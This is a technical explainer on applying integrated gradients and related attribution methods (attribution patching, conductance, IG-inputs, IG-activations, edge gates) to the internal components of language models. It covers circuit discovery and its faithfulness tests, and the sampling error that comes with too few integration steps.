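# Integrated gradients and the noise in gradient attributions for the internal components of neural networks

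## Gradients, patching and circuits

Integrated gradients divides a neural network's output among the things that produced it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to score how much each input, such as a pixel of an image or a word of a question, contributed to the network's answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, have since applied it to networks' internal parts. They score thousands of parts of a language model, keep the few with the largest scores, and study those as the mechanism behind some behaviour.

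The scores come from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as one number changes by a tiny amount. Researchers want to know the effect of larger changes, such as removing a component or giving it the value it would have had on another prompt. Integrated gradients is meant to capture these effects by averaging gradients over many points between the original and changed states. Researchers disagree about how well this works deep inside a language model.

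### The parts of a language model

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, represents each token of its prompt (a word or piece of a word) as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has an attention block followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Neither block replaces the vector it works on. Each computes an output and adds it in, so that after layer i the vector for a token is

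r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾

where a⁽ⁱ⁾ is the attention output and m⁽ⁱ⁾ the MLP output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: no processing happens in the stream, and each layer can use whatever earlier layers have added to it. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one number for each possible next token, with higher numbers for more probable tokens.

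An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. A head moves information from the stream at one token position to the stream at another. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and projects the result back down to the width of the stream. The numbers in the middle, after the nonlinearity and before the projection down, are the activations of the MLP's neurons. (Some papers apply the word to the coordinates of the projected output instead, so two "neuron circuits" may consist of different things.)

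The usual view has been that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find cleaner units. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector x as a weighted sum of many learned directions, with only a few non-zero weights at a time:

x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each direction vⱼ is a feature, fⱼ(x) is its activation, and b is a constant. The error term, ε(x), is what the autoencoder failed to capture. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a research model with 70 million parameters, and found that the error term accounted for 1–15% of the variance. They scored it alongside the features instead of discarding it.

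Components include heads, neurons, whole MLP blocks, features and the edges between any two of these. Unlike pixels and words, they are latent, meaning that the model computes their values from the input. A researcher can set a pixel to black without changing the rest of the image. Overwriting a neuron's value in the middle of a run is also possible, but because that value depends on everything upstream of it, the change may put the model into a state that no prompt would produce. Researchers also face a choice that doesn't arise for pixels: they can change the neuron's value directly, or change the input so that the neuron's value changes as a result.

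### Activation patching and its cheap estimate

The most direct way to learn what a component does is to change it and look at the output. Activation patching does this with two prompts that differ in one respect. Marks and colleagues give the example of "The teacher" and "The teachers", with a metric m equal to the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". One runs the model on the plural prompt and records a neuron's activation a′. Then one runs it on the singular prompt, writes a′ over the neuron's own activation a, and lets the later layers recompute. The effect of the neuron is the resulting change in the metric:

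effect = m(x, with a set to a′) − m(x)

A large effect means that this neuron strongly influences the choice between "is" and "are" for this pair of prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the same operation, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation.

The effect of a patch depends on its direction. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda considers a model that answers correctly if either of two parts does its job. Writing a corrupted value over one part in a clean run changes nothing, because the other part suffices. Writing a clean value over one part in a corrupted run restores the answer, because that part is enough. If the model needs both parts, the two results are reversed. So even an exact patching effect measures either necessity or sufficiency, and a component can have a large effect by one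 measure and none by the other.

Patching takes one run of the model per component per prompt. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. Nanda calculates that patching each of the 1,200 heads in the larger GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs.

Nanda's remedy was attribution patching, which treats the model as if it were linear near the unpatched run. It multiplies the change in activation by the gradient there:

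estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

For a component whose activation is a vector, such as a head's output, the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component in the model, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of components. In the GPT-2 XL case, Nanda estimates that this reduces computation about 30,000-fold. The same method works for edges, where it is called edge attribution patching (EAP). It multiplies the change in the upstream component's activation by the gradient with respect to the downstream component's input.

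In Nanda's own tests on GPT-2 small, the estimate tracked real patching well for small activations, such as the outputs of heads, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. Part of the reason is layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a fixed length before each block. Replacing the entire stream is a large change relative to that length, and the estimate assigns no effect to movement along the direction in which the stream already points. Nanda recommended using the technique to generate hypotheses and then testing them with real patching, and thought false negatives were worse than false positives. That seems right, because a component that scores too high leads to one wasted check, but nobody checks one that scores near zero.

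False negatives do occur. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares attribution patching's estimates with the exact effects on fourteen combinations of model and task, using models of 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ran from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One GPT-2 head, previously identified as a detector of repeated tokens, ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The errors are also spread unevenly across components. In a GPT-2 example from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), four components account for 80% of the total error.

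### Integrated gradients

Saturation is one source of such errors. If the output has levelled off where the gradient is taken, both the gradient and the score are near zero, no matter how much the component contributed to bringing the output to that level. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and *Beyond Patching* (2026) both give this as the reason for replacing the single gradient in EAP with an average of gradients along a path.

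Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so f equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. If the baseline, the reference point for measuring change, is x = 0 and the input is x = 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused the rise. But the gradient at x = 2 is 0, so multiplying the gradient by the change in x gives a score of 0 × 2 = 0. Using the gradient at the baseline instead gives 1 × 2 = 2, which is double the true change in output.

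Integrated gradients takes the gradient all along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. For feature i of a network F,

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the network's input moves from the baseline to x. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the factor in front is the total change in the feature. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so the average is ½. The feature changes by 2, so the score is 1, which equals the rise in the output.

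For a real network one replaces the integral with a sum over n evenly spaced points, where n is the step count:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/n) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/n)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, n

Approximating the integral with a sum introduces its own error. With five steps, the sample points in the example are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at two of them and 0 at the other three, which gives a score of 0.8. With 25 steps, the score is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which was highly nonlinear. Researchers who score the internal components of language models have tended to use far fewer, because each step requires another backward pass. Marks and colleagues used ten, and Hanna and colleagues used five.

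The case for the method in 2017 rested on axioms. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient breaks this rule in the example above. A stronger property is conservation, which requires the scores to add up to the whole change in output:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Integrated gradients satisfies conservation by the fundamental theorem of calculus, up to the error from approximating the integral with a sum. Conservation implies sensitivity, because if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature must receive the entire change in output. Users can also check whether they have taken enough steps by adding up the scores. If the total is not close to the change in output, they need more steps.

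Sundararajan and colleagues also required implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function should yield the same scores, however they are built internally. Gradients meet this requirement, but layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that replaces the gradient with special backward rules for each kind of operation, does not. This is somewhat relevant to the present dispute because the main current rival to integrated gradients borrows from layer-wise relevance propagation.

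The axioms still leave room for choice. For F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is the smaller variable along the whole straight-line path. Averaging over the two paths that change one variable at a time gives each variable ½, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either answer seems "somewhat subjective". The baseline must also be chosen. They suggest a black image for vision and an all-zero embedding for text. For the components of a language model, the usual options are zero and the activation from a counterfactual prompt.

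Sundararajan, Taly and Yan turned to axioms because they had found no experiment that could tell whether a strange result came from the attribution method, the model, or the unnatural image created by removing pixels. Inside a language model, researchers can check a component's attribution against the effect of patching that component. But patching has a similar problem to removing pixels, because it may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

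### Choosing and testing a circuit

A circuit is a small subgraph of a model's components that accounts for its behaviour on some task. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that names Mary and John and then has John hand a drink to somebody. The correct next word is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI) and has become a standard test. The circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that John occurs twice, others steer attention away from John, and a group of "name mover" heads copies the remaining name to the output.

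Wang and colleagues found those heads by working backwards from the output, one set of experiments at a time. Attribution scores automate the search. Researchers average each component's score over a set of prompts, rank the components by absolute score, and keep the top k or all those above a threshold. They use the absolute value because some components push against the right answer, as two of the heads in the IOI circuit do, and an accurate account of the model has to include them. Hanna and colleagues instead add edges one by one in a greedy search, which they found gives better circuits than taking the top-scoring edges. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) ranks neurons by their measured causal effect rather than by an estimate.

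Next comes the test of whether the chosen components really suffice. In the version that Marks and colleagues use, one runs the model with every component outside the circuit C fixed at its average activation over a dataset. This is mean ablation. It removes the information that varies from prompt to prompt and keeps what is constant. Write m(C) for the average metric in that condition, m(M) for the full model, and m(∅) for the model with all components at their averages. Then

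faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A value of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with everything ablated. The score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out components that work against the answer.

The result depends on how components are ablated. Wang and colleagues rejected setting them to zero, because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may depend on the average activation as a constant offset. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses averages, partly because they lead to much more complete circuits than activation patching, but repeats the criticism that they can push a model outside its normal range and remove variation it depends on. Hanna and colleagues use activations from the corrupted prompt instead, and expect averages to give similar results.

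Faithfulness alone is a weak test, because a model may do the same job twice. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, performance fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, had taken over the work. This compensation is self-repair, and it means that a circuit can be perfectly faithful while missing a good part of the mechanism. Hence the second measure, which ablates the circuit and leaves everything else running. With M∖C for the rest of the model,

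circuit completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here the ideal is 0, meaning that nothing useful remains without the circuit. The formula above checks only the case where the whole circuit is removed. Wang and colleagues originally set a much stricter test, which required the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the removal of any subset K of the circuit. Their 26 heads failed that test. A greedy search found subsets whose removal left a gap between the circuit and the full model of up to 87% of the model's original performance.

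The word "completeness" has two meanings. In the literature on integrated gradients, it means conservation, the property that scores add up to the change in output. In the literature on circuits, it means the measure just defined, which is unrelated to sums of scores and for which lower is better. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses both senses within a few pages.

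### The dispute

Marks and colleagues built their circuits with integrated gradients because they found it "more expensive but more accurate" than a single gradient, especially for components in the early layers. Arora and colleagues call the same method "noisy on deep models and expensive to compute accurately". They prefer relevance patching (RelP), which uses the attribution patching formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient computed using modified backward rules. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needs ten. *RelP* (2025), which introduced the technique under that name, also reports that it finds more faithful neuron circuits than integrated gradients.

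Direct measurements of the scores are inconclusive. Zhang and Wang applied integrated gradients to each head separately, with ten steps. On the IOI task in GPT-2, the error for the top five heads fell from 18% to 3%, but on a factual-recall task in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model it fell only from 69% to 64%. They did not run the computation at 8 billion parameters, where it would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task.

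A circuit depends only on how its components' scores rank, and mostly on the ranking near the cutoff. Large errors do no harm if they leave components on the same side of the cutoff, but a modest error near it can change the circuit. Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate scores for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit, since the test ablates many components together. The disagreement is therefore about whether gradients averaged along a path, with as few steps as possible, are accurate enough to choose a circuit's components, rather than whether integrated gradients is a good attribution method in general.

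## Three ways to apply integrated gradients inside a network

When applied to inputs, integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. In a language model, the line runs between the embeddings of two prompts, because one can't blend two strings of text.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves along the straight line x(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), while the value y(α) that the network computes for an internal component follows whatever curve the network's weights produce. A neuron's value may stay at zero for most of the path and jump near the end, or overshoot its final value and come back. Researchers can let the component follow this curve, or hold the input fixed and overwrite the component's value so that it moves in a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues did not cover internal components in 2017. Conductance, IG-inputs and IG-activations have come into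 use since then, and these three methods can give the same component different scores.

### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, took the integrated gradient of an input and worked out how much of it flows through a given neuron. For a layer of neurons y₁, y₂, …, the chain rule splits the gradient of the output F into one term per neuron:

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂F/∂yⱼ) × (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)

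Keeping only the term for neuron y, and leaving the rest of the formula for integrated gradients alone, gives the conductance of y for input i:

Condᵢ(y) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Both derivatives are those at x(α). Adding up over all the inputs gives the neuron's total conductance, which serves as its attribution score.

In this form the score is expensive, because it needs the derivative of every neuron with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images for this reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a way around the problem. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is just the rate at which input i changes with α. So when one moves the sum over inputs inside the integral, the chain rule collapses it into the rate at which the neuron itself changes:

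Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ) × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) = dy/dα

Total conductance is therefore

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) × (dy/dα) dα ≈ Σₖ [∂F(x⁽ᵏ⁾)/∂y] × [y(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − y(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)], for k = 1, …, n

where x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input after k of n steps. At each step one multiplies the gradient by the distance the neuron has just moved. There is no factor of 1/n, since the small movements already add up to the total change. About n forward and backward passes give the conductance of every component in the model.

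Like integrated gradients, conductance satisfies conservation. The scores of all the neurons in a hidden layer add up to F(x) − F(x′) if the input affects the output only through that layer. This condition holds in a plain stack of layers but not for the neurons in one MLP of a transformer, because the residual stream carries information past them. The scores do add up to F(x) − F(x′) for the whole residual stream after a given layer, taken over all token positions. Adding up scores from several layers counts the same attribution several times.

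Early tests of conductance had mixed results. Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters (groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image) from an image classifier one at a time. The resulting damage had a correlation of 0.79 with the conductance scores, but 0.92 with the product of gradient and activation. They attributed this to the test, since removing one filter is much like taking a gradient in one large step. When they trained small classifiers on only five filters chosen by each method, conductance did better, with 69% accuracy against 57%.

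In a classifier of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues took the 10% of neurons in a layer that had moved furthest from their baseline values, reset them all at once, and compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In both layers, the average error of conductance was within 0.3% of the error from a single gradient times the change in activation. DeepLIFT, an earlier method by two of the three researchers that replaces the integral with special rules for nonlinearities, had an error 43% lower in the second layer. Shrikumar and colleagues still advised against the single gradient because of saturation, and warned that it might not match conductance elsewhere. But neither test shows that following the neuron's curve predicts the effect of removing it better than a single gradient does.

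Conductance has had little use in circuit research. Arora and colleagues call it "arguably the most principled application" of integrated gradients to internals and regret that recent benchmarks leave it out. Outside circuit research, *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses the version by Shrikumar and colleagues to score neurons in a language model that ranks search results.

### IG-inputs

EAP-IG, the method that Hanna and colleagues introduced for edges, also moves the input and lets the components follow. But it averages the gradient over the path first and multiplies by the total change afterwards. For a single component the formula is

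IG-inputs(y) = [y(x) − y(x′)] × (1/n) × Σₖ ∂F(x⁽ᵏ⁾)/∂y

For an edge, the change is that of the upstream component and the gradient is taken at the downstream component's input. (The appendix in which Arora and colleagues compare the variants omits the factor 1/n from this formula and from the one for IG-activations, though their main text includes it for IG-activations. Without it every score is n times too large. The ranking stays the same, but the scores no longer estimate an effect on the output.)

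Without the multiplication by the total change, the formula gives internal influence, a measure Leino and colleagues proposed in 2018. Dhamdhere and colleagues objected that this measure can have the wrong sign. For example, if y = −x and F = y, raising x from 0 to 1 lowers F by 1, but the average gradient of F with respect to y is +1. Multiplying by the change in y, which is −1, gives the correct value of −1.

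It doesn't repair every case. Take a chain with one component, y = x² and F = y², and move x from 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 1, and the whole rise passes through y. The gradient of F with respect to y is 2y, or 2x² in terms of the input, and y changes at the rate 2x. Then

conductance = ∫₀¹ 2x² × 2x dx = 1

IG-inputs = (1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ 2x² dx = 2/3

IG-inputs underestimates the effect by a third because it gives equal weight to every gradient along the path, although y changes most near the end, where the gradient is also largest. More steps would not help, since the exact integral is 2/3.

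The gap has a simple general form. If gₖ is the gradient at step k and Δyₖ is the component's movement in that step, then

conductance − IG-inputs = n × Cov(gₖ, Δyₖ)

where Cov is the covariance over the n steps. Arora and colleagues say that IG-inputs has a "misspecified" path integral, because it ignores the possibility that y moves by different amounts at different steps. They consider it a reasonable approximation if the step size is roughly constant. The covariance shows that it is also accurate if the gradient is roughly constant, or if gradient and step size vary independently. The bad case is a component that switches on abruptly just where the output becomes more or less sensitive to it. A neuron that stays at zero for nine tenths of the path gets a score made up mostly of gradients from a stretch where it wasn't moving.

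How often this happens in language models probably depends on the baseline. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the activations for a clean prompt and its corrupted version are fairly close together, unlike those for a photograph and a black image. If so, the curves are short and may be nearly straight, and IG-inputs should be closer to conductance than with a baseline of zero.

### IG-activations

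The third construction keeps the input fixed and treats the component as if it were an input. Marks and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt, overwrite the component's value with a blend of its clean value y and its baseline value y′, and take the gradient there. With y⁽ᵏ⁾ = y′ + (k/n)(y − y′), the score is

IG-activations(y) = (y − y′) × (1/n) × Σₖ ∂F(x, with y set to y⁽ᵏ⁾)/∂y

The published formulas sample slightly different points. Marks and colleagues include the baseline end of the line and leave out the clean end, while Hanna and colleagues, who interpolate between inputs, do the opposite. With a single step, EAP-IG therefore reduces to ordinary edge attribution patching, whereas the formula from Marks and colleagues would use the gradient at the patched value. The difference disappears as the number of steps n grows.

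If only one component moves, this score has an exact meaning. Let h(α) be the output when the component has the value y′ + α(y − y′) and everything upstream is as in the clean run. The derivative of h is (y − y′) × ∂F/∂y, which is what the formula averages. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

∫₀¹ h′(α) dα = h(1) − h(0) = F(x) − F(x, with y set to y′)

The first term is the output of the clean run and the second is the output after patching. So with enough steps, IG-activations for a component on its own equals the effect of activation patching, apart from the sign convention. In the chain above, IG-activations gives ∫₀¹ 2y dy = 1, the same as conductance.

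Exact effects need not add up to the total change in output, though. Suppose that two components both copy the input, y₁ = y₂ = x, and the output is their product, F = y₁ × y₂. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output again rises from 0 to 1. On the input's path, the gradient with respect to y₁ is y₂, which equals x, so conductance gives y₁ a score of ∫₀¹ x dx = 1/2. IG-inputs also gives 1/2, since both components move at a constant rate. By symmetry, y₂ gets the same score, so the total is 1. IG-activations holds y₂ at its clean value of 1 while y₁ moves, so the gradient is 1 all the way and the score is 1. The same is true for y₂, so the scores add up to 2 for a change of 1. Both answers are correct, but they measure different things. IG-activations measures the effect of setting one component to zero, which here removes the entire output, while conductance and IG-inputs divide the total change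 between the components.

IG-activations is unnecessary for a single component, because one patched run gives the same exact number without an integral. It becomes worthwhile only when many components share the same passes, and then those components no longer change one at a time.

Marks and colleagues write that the calculation can run in parallel for any number of components that don't depend on each other, but not when one component is downstream of another. Overwriting the downstream component cuts it off from everything before it, so the upstream component would get no credit for its effect through the downstream one. Marks and colleagues therefore go through the model one sublayer at a time. Hanna and colleagues describe each sublayer (the embeddings, a block of attention heads, an MLP, or the residual stream at one point) as taking n forward passes, which is only possible if all the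 features in the sublayer and the autoencoder's error term are changed together.

Moving them together changes what the scores mean. Features in the same sublayer don't affect each other's values, but they can interact in later layers, as y₁ and y₂ do in the product. If those two move together, the gradient for y₁ rises from 0 to 1 along the line and each component gets 1/2, not its patching effect of 1. In general, the scores within the sublayer add up to the effect of patching the whole sublayer at once:

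Σⱼ IG-activations(yⱼ) = F(x) − F(x, with every yⱼ set to y′ⱼ)

This is conservation within a group. The right-hand side also equals the full difference between the two prompts when the group is the residual stream at one depth, since replacing the entire stream amounts to switching prompts. It generally doesn't when the group is an attention block or an MLP, because the rest of the stream still carries the clean prompt.

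Arora and colleagues, who chose IG-activations for their comparison with RelP, write the formula for one component moving alone. But they built on the code by Marks and colleagues and count ten backward passes, far too few to move neurons one by one, so their scores are presumably also shares of a joint effect. If so, the sharing causes part of any mismatch between these scores and single-component patching, and taking more steps would not remove that part.

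Going sublayer by sublayer takes more passes in deeper models. Marks and colleagues had autoencoders for 19 sublayers of Pythia-70M, so ten steps for each sublayer take 190 passes per pair of prompts. Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, has 26 layers with three sublayers each, so the same method takes 780 passes. Conductance and IG-inputs would take about ten in either model.

### Interpolating gates instead of activations

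A fourth variant avoids the question of how a component should move by adding something to the model that really can move freely. Each edge e gets a gate tₑ, a number between 0 and 1 that determines whether the edge belongs to the circuit. The edge then carries the blend

tₑ × v + (1 − tₑ) × v′

where v is the upstream component's current output and v′ is its output on the counterfactual prompt. With every gate at 1 the model runs normally, and with every gate at 0 it behaves as if it had received the counterfactual prompt. The score of an edge is the average gradient of the output with respect to its gate, as all the gates open together:

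score(e) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∂F/∂tₑ, with every gate at k/n

AutoCircuit, a software library by Miller and colleagues, implements this. According to its documentation page, *mask gradient*, taking the gradient only at the unpatched end, with a logit as the output, is exactly edge attribution patching.

Unlike latent variables, gates can all be set independently, so this is ordinary integrated gradients with the gates as inputs, and the scores of all the edges in the model add up to the difference in output between the two prompts. It takes n passes however deep the model is. However, edges in a sequence share the credit. In the chain y = x², F = y², with a gate s on the edge into y and a gate t on the edge out of it, the output at x = 1 is s⁴t². Opening both gates together gives the first edge a score of 2/3 and the second 1/3, although cutting either one would reduce the output to zero. A longer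 chain would divide the same total among more edges.

The table shows how each method scores the components of the two small networks and how much compute it needs with n steps. For gates, the table gives the score of the edge from the component to the output.

| Method | y in F = y², y = x² | y₁ and y₂ in F = y₁y₂ | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 1 | 1 each | one per component |
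| Conductance | 1 | 1/2 each | n |
| IG-inputs | 2/3 | 1/2 each | n |
| IG-activations, one component at a time | 1 | 1 each | n per component |
| IG-activations, one sublayer at a time | 1 | 1/2 each | n per sublayer |
| Gates | 1/3 | 1/4 each | n |

Hanna and colleagues also point out that all the gates move at once. Each component's current output therefore already reflects the partly open gates upstream, so the score does not isolate the effect of one edge. Circuits built from these scores did worse than those from EAP-IG on five of their six tasks.

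### What remains of the axioms

Much of the appeal of integrated gradients for inputs came from the claim that only path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path, can satisfy its axioms. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that this claim was false as stated. Sundararajan and colleagues had borrowed it from a theorem about sharing costs, which assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost, whereas a neural network's output can fall when an input increases. Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom that no feature may get a negative score if moving features from their baseline values towards their actual values never lowers the output. They then proved that the methods satisfying conservation, linearity, this new axiom and a rule that irrelevant features score zero are exactly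 the averages of path methods over monotone paths, along which each feature moves in only one direction. The proof holds for smooth functions and, with some conditions, for networks with ReLUs.

For internal neurons, Lundstrom and colleagues split the network into F(x) = G(H(x)), where H computes a layer's values from the input and G computes the output from those values. Let IGᵢⱼ be the part of input i's integrated gradient that flows through neuron j. Summing IGᵢⱼ over the neurons gives the ordinary integrated gradient of input i, and summing it over the inputs gives the conductance of neuron j. Conductance is a path method for G along the curve that the layer's values trace as the input moves. They point out that this curve need not be monotone, so their repaired theorem does not cover conductance in general.

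The consequences can be odd. Suppose that a layer holds a copy of x and a neuron y = x(1 − x), and that the output is x × y. As x goes from 0 to 1, y rises to 1/4 and returns to 0, so it has the same value in both runs and patching it changes nothing. IG-inputs and IG-activations both give it 0. Its conductance is

∫₀¹ x × (1 − 2x) dx = −1/6

and the copy of x gets +1/6, so the scores still add up to the output change of zero. With inputs on a straight line, a feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero, and this is why conservation implied sensitivity there. With conductance that guarantee is gone. IG-activations for a complete layer does keep it, because it is simply integrated gradients on a straight line applied to G. IG-inputs keeps it too, thanks to the factor for total change, but gives up conservation, as the score of 2/3 showed.

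Lundstrom and colleagues also summed the table's entries IGᵢⱼ over only some of the inputs, which ranks neurons by their contribution to the attribution for one region of an image. In a photograph of two traffic lights, they scored the neurons of a convolutional layer for the region around the right-hand light and set the top 1% to zero. The classifier's confidence rose from 0.981 to 0.996, and the attributions moved to the left-hand light. When they instead removed the top 1% by total conductance, the confidence fell to 0.939 and the attributions scattered over the picture. In a language model, the same method could sum over the tokens of one name in a prompt. IG-activations has no equivalent, because it never varies the input.

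## What the evidence of noise shows

"Noise" in integrated gradients can mean two things. One is sampling error, which comes from approximating the integral with a sum. It shrinks as the number of steps grows and usually shows up as scores that do not add up to the change in output. The other is noise in the gradients themselves, which may fluctuate along the path or respond to features that have little to do with the answer. In that case the scores can add up perfectly, and taking more steps only estimates the same unwanted scores more precisely.

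A function of two variables shows the second kind on its own:

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ × x₁(1 − x₁)

Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). At the input, setting x₂ to zero leaves the output at 1. At the baseline, setting x₂ to one leaves it at 0. But x₂ does raise the output in between, where x₁ is a fraction, so integrated gradients gives it

∫₀¹ α(1 − α) dα = 1/6

and gives x₁ the other 5/6. The score of 1/6 is exact. Someone who wants to know what matters for this input would still call it noise.

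*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) notes that travelling along a fixed path on a different schedule, such as slowly at first and then faster, leaves the integral unchanged. This distinguishes the two kinds of noise. If moving the sample points along the path changes the scores, the difference is sampling error. The second kind of noise changes only when the path itself changes.

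The same work gives a standard bound on sampling error. If the path segment has length ‖Δ‖ and the gradient changes along it at a rate of at most L, then with m points

|error| ≤ L‖Δ‖² / 2m

Integrating a smooth function takes few points. If the points are at the middle of each interval instead of the end, the error falls with the square of the number of points. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026), which scores the agents in large simulated populations, measured a relative error of 0.4% with five points and about 0.0001% with 300. Five steps, the number Hanna and colleagues used for circuits, can therefore be enough, depending on how abruptly the gradient changes.

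### Step counts for BERT and RoBERTa

The main evidence of sampling error in language models comes from *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* (Makino, Asazuma and colleagues, 2024), which Arora and colleagues cite to support their claim that the method is noisy. The study covers the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two older models that read a whole text at once. Makino and colleagues trained the models to classify texts from three datasets: AG News (news in four categories), 20 News (twenty categories) and SST-2 (positive or negative sentences). They drew 100 test texts at random for each combination of model and dataset, 1,200 in all.

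For each text they computed integrated gradients for the input embeddings, added up the scores, and compared the sum with the true change in the output probability:

relative error = |Σᵢ IGᵢ − (F(x) − F(x′))| / |F(x) − F(x′)|

The baseline x′ was the vector for which the model's class probabilities were most even. For approximating the integral, evenly spaced Riemann sums were consistently better than Gauss–Legendre integration, which places its points unevenly and weights them, so the main results use Riemann sums.

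For BERT-large on AG News, the error fell to 5% or less within 100 steps for more than 60 of the 100 texts, and within 1,000 steps for 98. Several texts had errors above 100% even with more than 1,000 steps, and some errors still exceeded 700% at 5,000 steps. For one text, the error rose and fell sharply as the step count increased, so adding steps sometimes made the result worse.

Makino and colleagues explain this by the shape of the gradient along the path. The gradient is close to zero nearly everywhere and large in a few narrow stretches, whose position and width differ from text to text. If no sample point falls in such a stretch, the sum misses it. In one text they show, the error was largest at 270 steps and smallest at 870, and the 870 points included a spike that the 270 points missed. The errors were also concentrated in a few features, while the scores of the others hardly changed.

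A single sigmoid reproduces this behaviour. Suppose that the output along the path is

F(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−200(α − 0.15)))

The output stays near 0, climbs to nearly 1 in a narrow stretch around α = 0.15, and then stays there, so the true change is 1. The gradient is 50 at the centre of the climb but only 0.009 at a distance of 0.05. With ten steps, the nearest sample points are 0.1 and 0.2, and the estimated change is about 0.002. With twenty steps, one point falls exactly on 0.15 and alone contributes 50/20 = 2.5 to the estimate.

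| Steps | Sum (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 2.50 |
| 35 | 0.97 |
| 36 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.00 |

Doubling the steps from 10 to 20 raises the error from almost 100% to 150%. Moving the ten points to the middle of their intervals doesn't help either, because one of them then lands on 0.15 and the sum is 5. With 100 steps, several points lie within the climb and the sum is accurate to 0.2%, but the bound above guarantees an error below 5% only with about 38,000 steps.

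The rows for 35 and 36 steps also show a weakness in the count of texts that converged. Makino and colleagues defined the ideal step count as the first one at which the error is within 5%. For the sigmoid that is 35, but at 36 steps the error is back up to 32%. A text may therefore have met the 5% threshold by luck at some count below 100 and missed it at the next. The figures of 60 and 98 are best read as upper limits on how many texts had an error that settled within 5%.

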